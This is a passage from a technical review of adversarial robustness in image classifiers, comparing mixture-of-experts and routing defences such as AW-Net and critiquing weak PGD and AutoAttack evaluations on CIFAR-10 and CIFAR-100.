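Croce and colleagues explain that optimisation and randomness can hide useful gradients from an attack without removing the network's weaknesses. AW-Net computes its factors directly, with no optimisation or randomness at test time, so attacks can follow its gradients more easily. The findings therefore justify testing AW-Net with stronger attacks, but they do not prove that it would fail.

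### Mixtures of experts

A mixture of experts extends routing to several subnetworks, called experts. For each picture, a router selects a few experts or weights the outputs of all of them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Mixture-of-Expert Training for Convolutional Neural Networks*, treated different subsets of a layer's filters as experts. After ordinary adversarial training, this network was less robust than a small static network the size of a single path through it. An attacker can target the router's choice or the selected filters, and training one part disrupted the other. Training the two parts alternately raised robust accuracy to one to four points above that of the original static network.

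In an intermediate experiment relevant to Wei and colleagues' theory, they kept the filters from standard training and applied adversarial training only to the routers. Robust accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 rose from 0% to 37.64%. Choosing among standard filters can thus provide much of the measured robustness, though a small static network with adversarially trained filters did better, at 47.68%.

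Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Experts*, replaced blocks of ResNets with experts and trained the networks on CIFAR-100. Robustness improved noticeably only with adversarial training. They then switched off the router and sent every picture through the same expert. In several networks, some of these fixed experts were more robust than the full routed system, and up to 7.5 points more robust than an ordinary ResNet-18. Routing at test time was therefore not the source of their robustness. On clean pictures, the routed system was usually more accurate than any single expert.

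Recent papers report much higher accuracies on CIFAR-10, but their undefended networks also do suspiciously well. In *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) combined a standard and a robust mixture in a fixed ratio and trained them together. In *Divided We Fall*, Meymani and Razavi-Far (2025) weighted the outputs of nine ResNet-18 experts. The PGD results below use 50 steps and a budget of 8/255.

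| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: one mixture, no defence | 92.14% | 52.54% | 14.25% |
| Zhang and colleagues: two mixtures, trained together | 92.29% | 74.62% | 54.55% |
| Meymani and Razavi-Far: ResNet-18, no defence | 92.35% | 36.95% | Not reported |
| Meymani and Razavi-Far: nine experts | 91.19% | 64.37% | Not reported |

An effective attack should leave an undefended network with almost no accuracy. In Meymani and Razavi-Far's tests, PGD left an undefended ResNet-18 with accuracies of 52.54% and 36.95%. The ResNet-18 has no router that could have interfered with the attack, which suggests that the attack itself was weak. The tests therefore probably overestimate the robustness of the defended networks too.

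Even the AutoAttack figure overstates the robust accuracy of the two combined mixtures. When Zhang and colleagues computed perturbations against the standard mixture alone and gave the perturbed pictures to the whole system, its accuracy was 45.55%, nine points lower than when AutoAttack targeted the whole system. Its clean accuracy is 92.29%, so the average of clean and robust accuracy is at most 68.92%, nearly the same as AW-Net's.

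Newer systems depend even more on routing or randomness. *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* (2025) adds a network that identifies the type of attack and picks a matching router, which gives an attacker one more component to mislead. *DIGN* (2026) adds random noise and small trainable modules to a frozen network, increasing its number of weights by about 6%. It reports nearly the same accuracy under PGD, AutoAttack and other attacks as on clean inputs. This would be a major advance, because the gap between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack was 20 points in the best large static network. Researchers still need to test DIGN with attacks designed specifically for it, given the record of earlier adaptive defences.

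### A router and its filters as one architecture

AW-Net's filters, router and both sets of batch normalisation are all fixed after training. The "different weights" for each picture are intermediate results that AW-Net computes from the picture, much as every network computes different channel values for different pictures. AW-Net would therefore be a counterexample to a claim that no fixed set of parameters can be both accurate and robust.

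Whether we call such a system one network or several is partly a matter of choice. *Laws of Learning Dynamics and the Core of Learners* (2026) points out that different combinations of internal models and routing rules can produce the same function. For example, we can describe AW-Net as applying different filters to each picture or, equally, as applying the same filters to every picture and then multiplying each output channel by a number from the router.

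If AW-Net were clearly better than every static network of its size, that would show a limitation only of networks that apply the same filters to every input and don't multiply channel values by a router's factors. A larger static network could still approximate AW-Net, because with enough ReLU units it can compute these products as accurately as desired, provided the factors and channel values are bounded. The advantage of input-dependent filters would then be that they need fewer weights or are easier to train.
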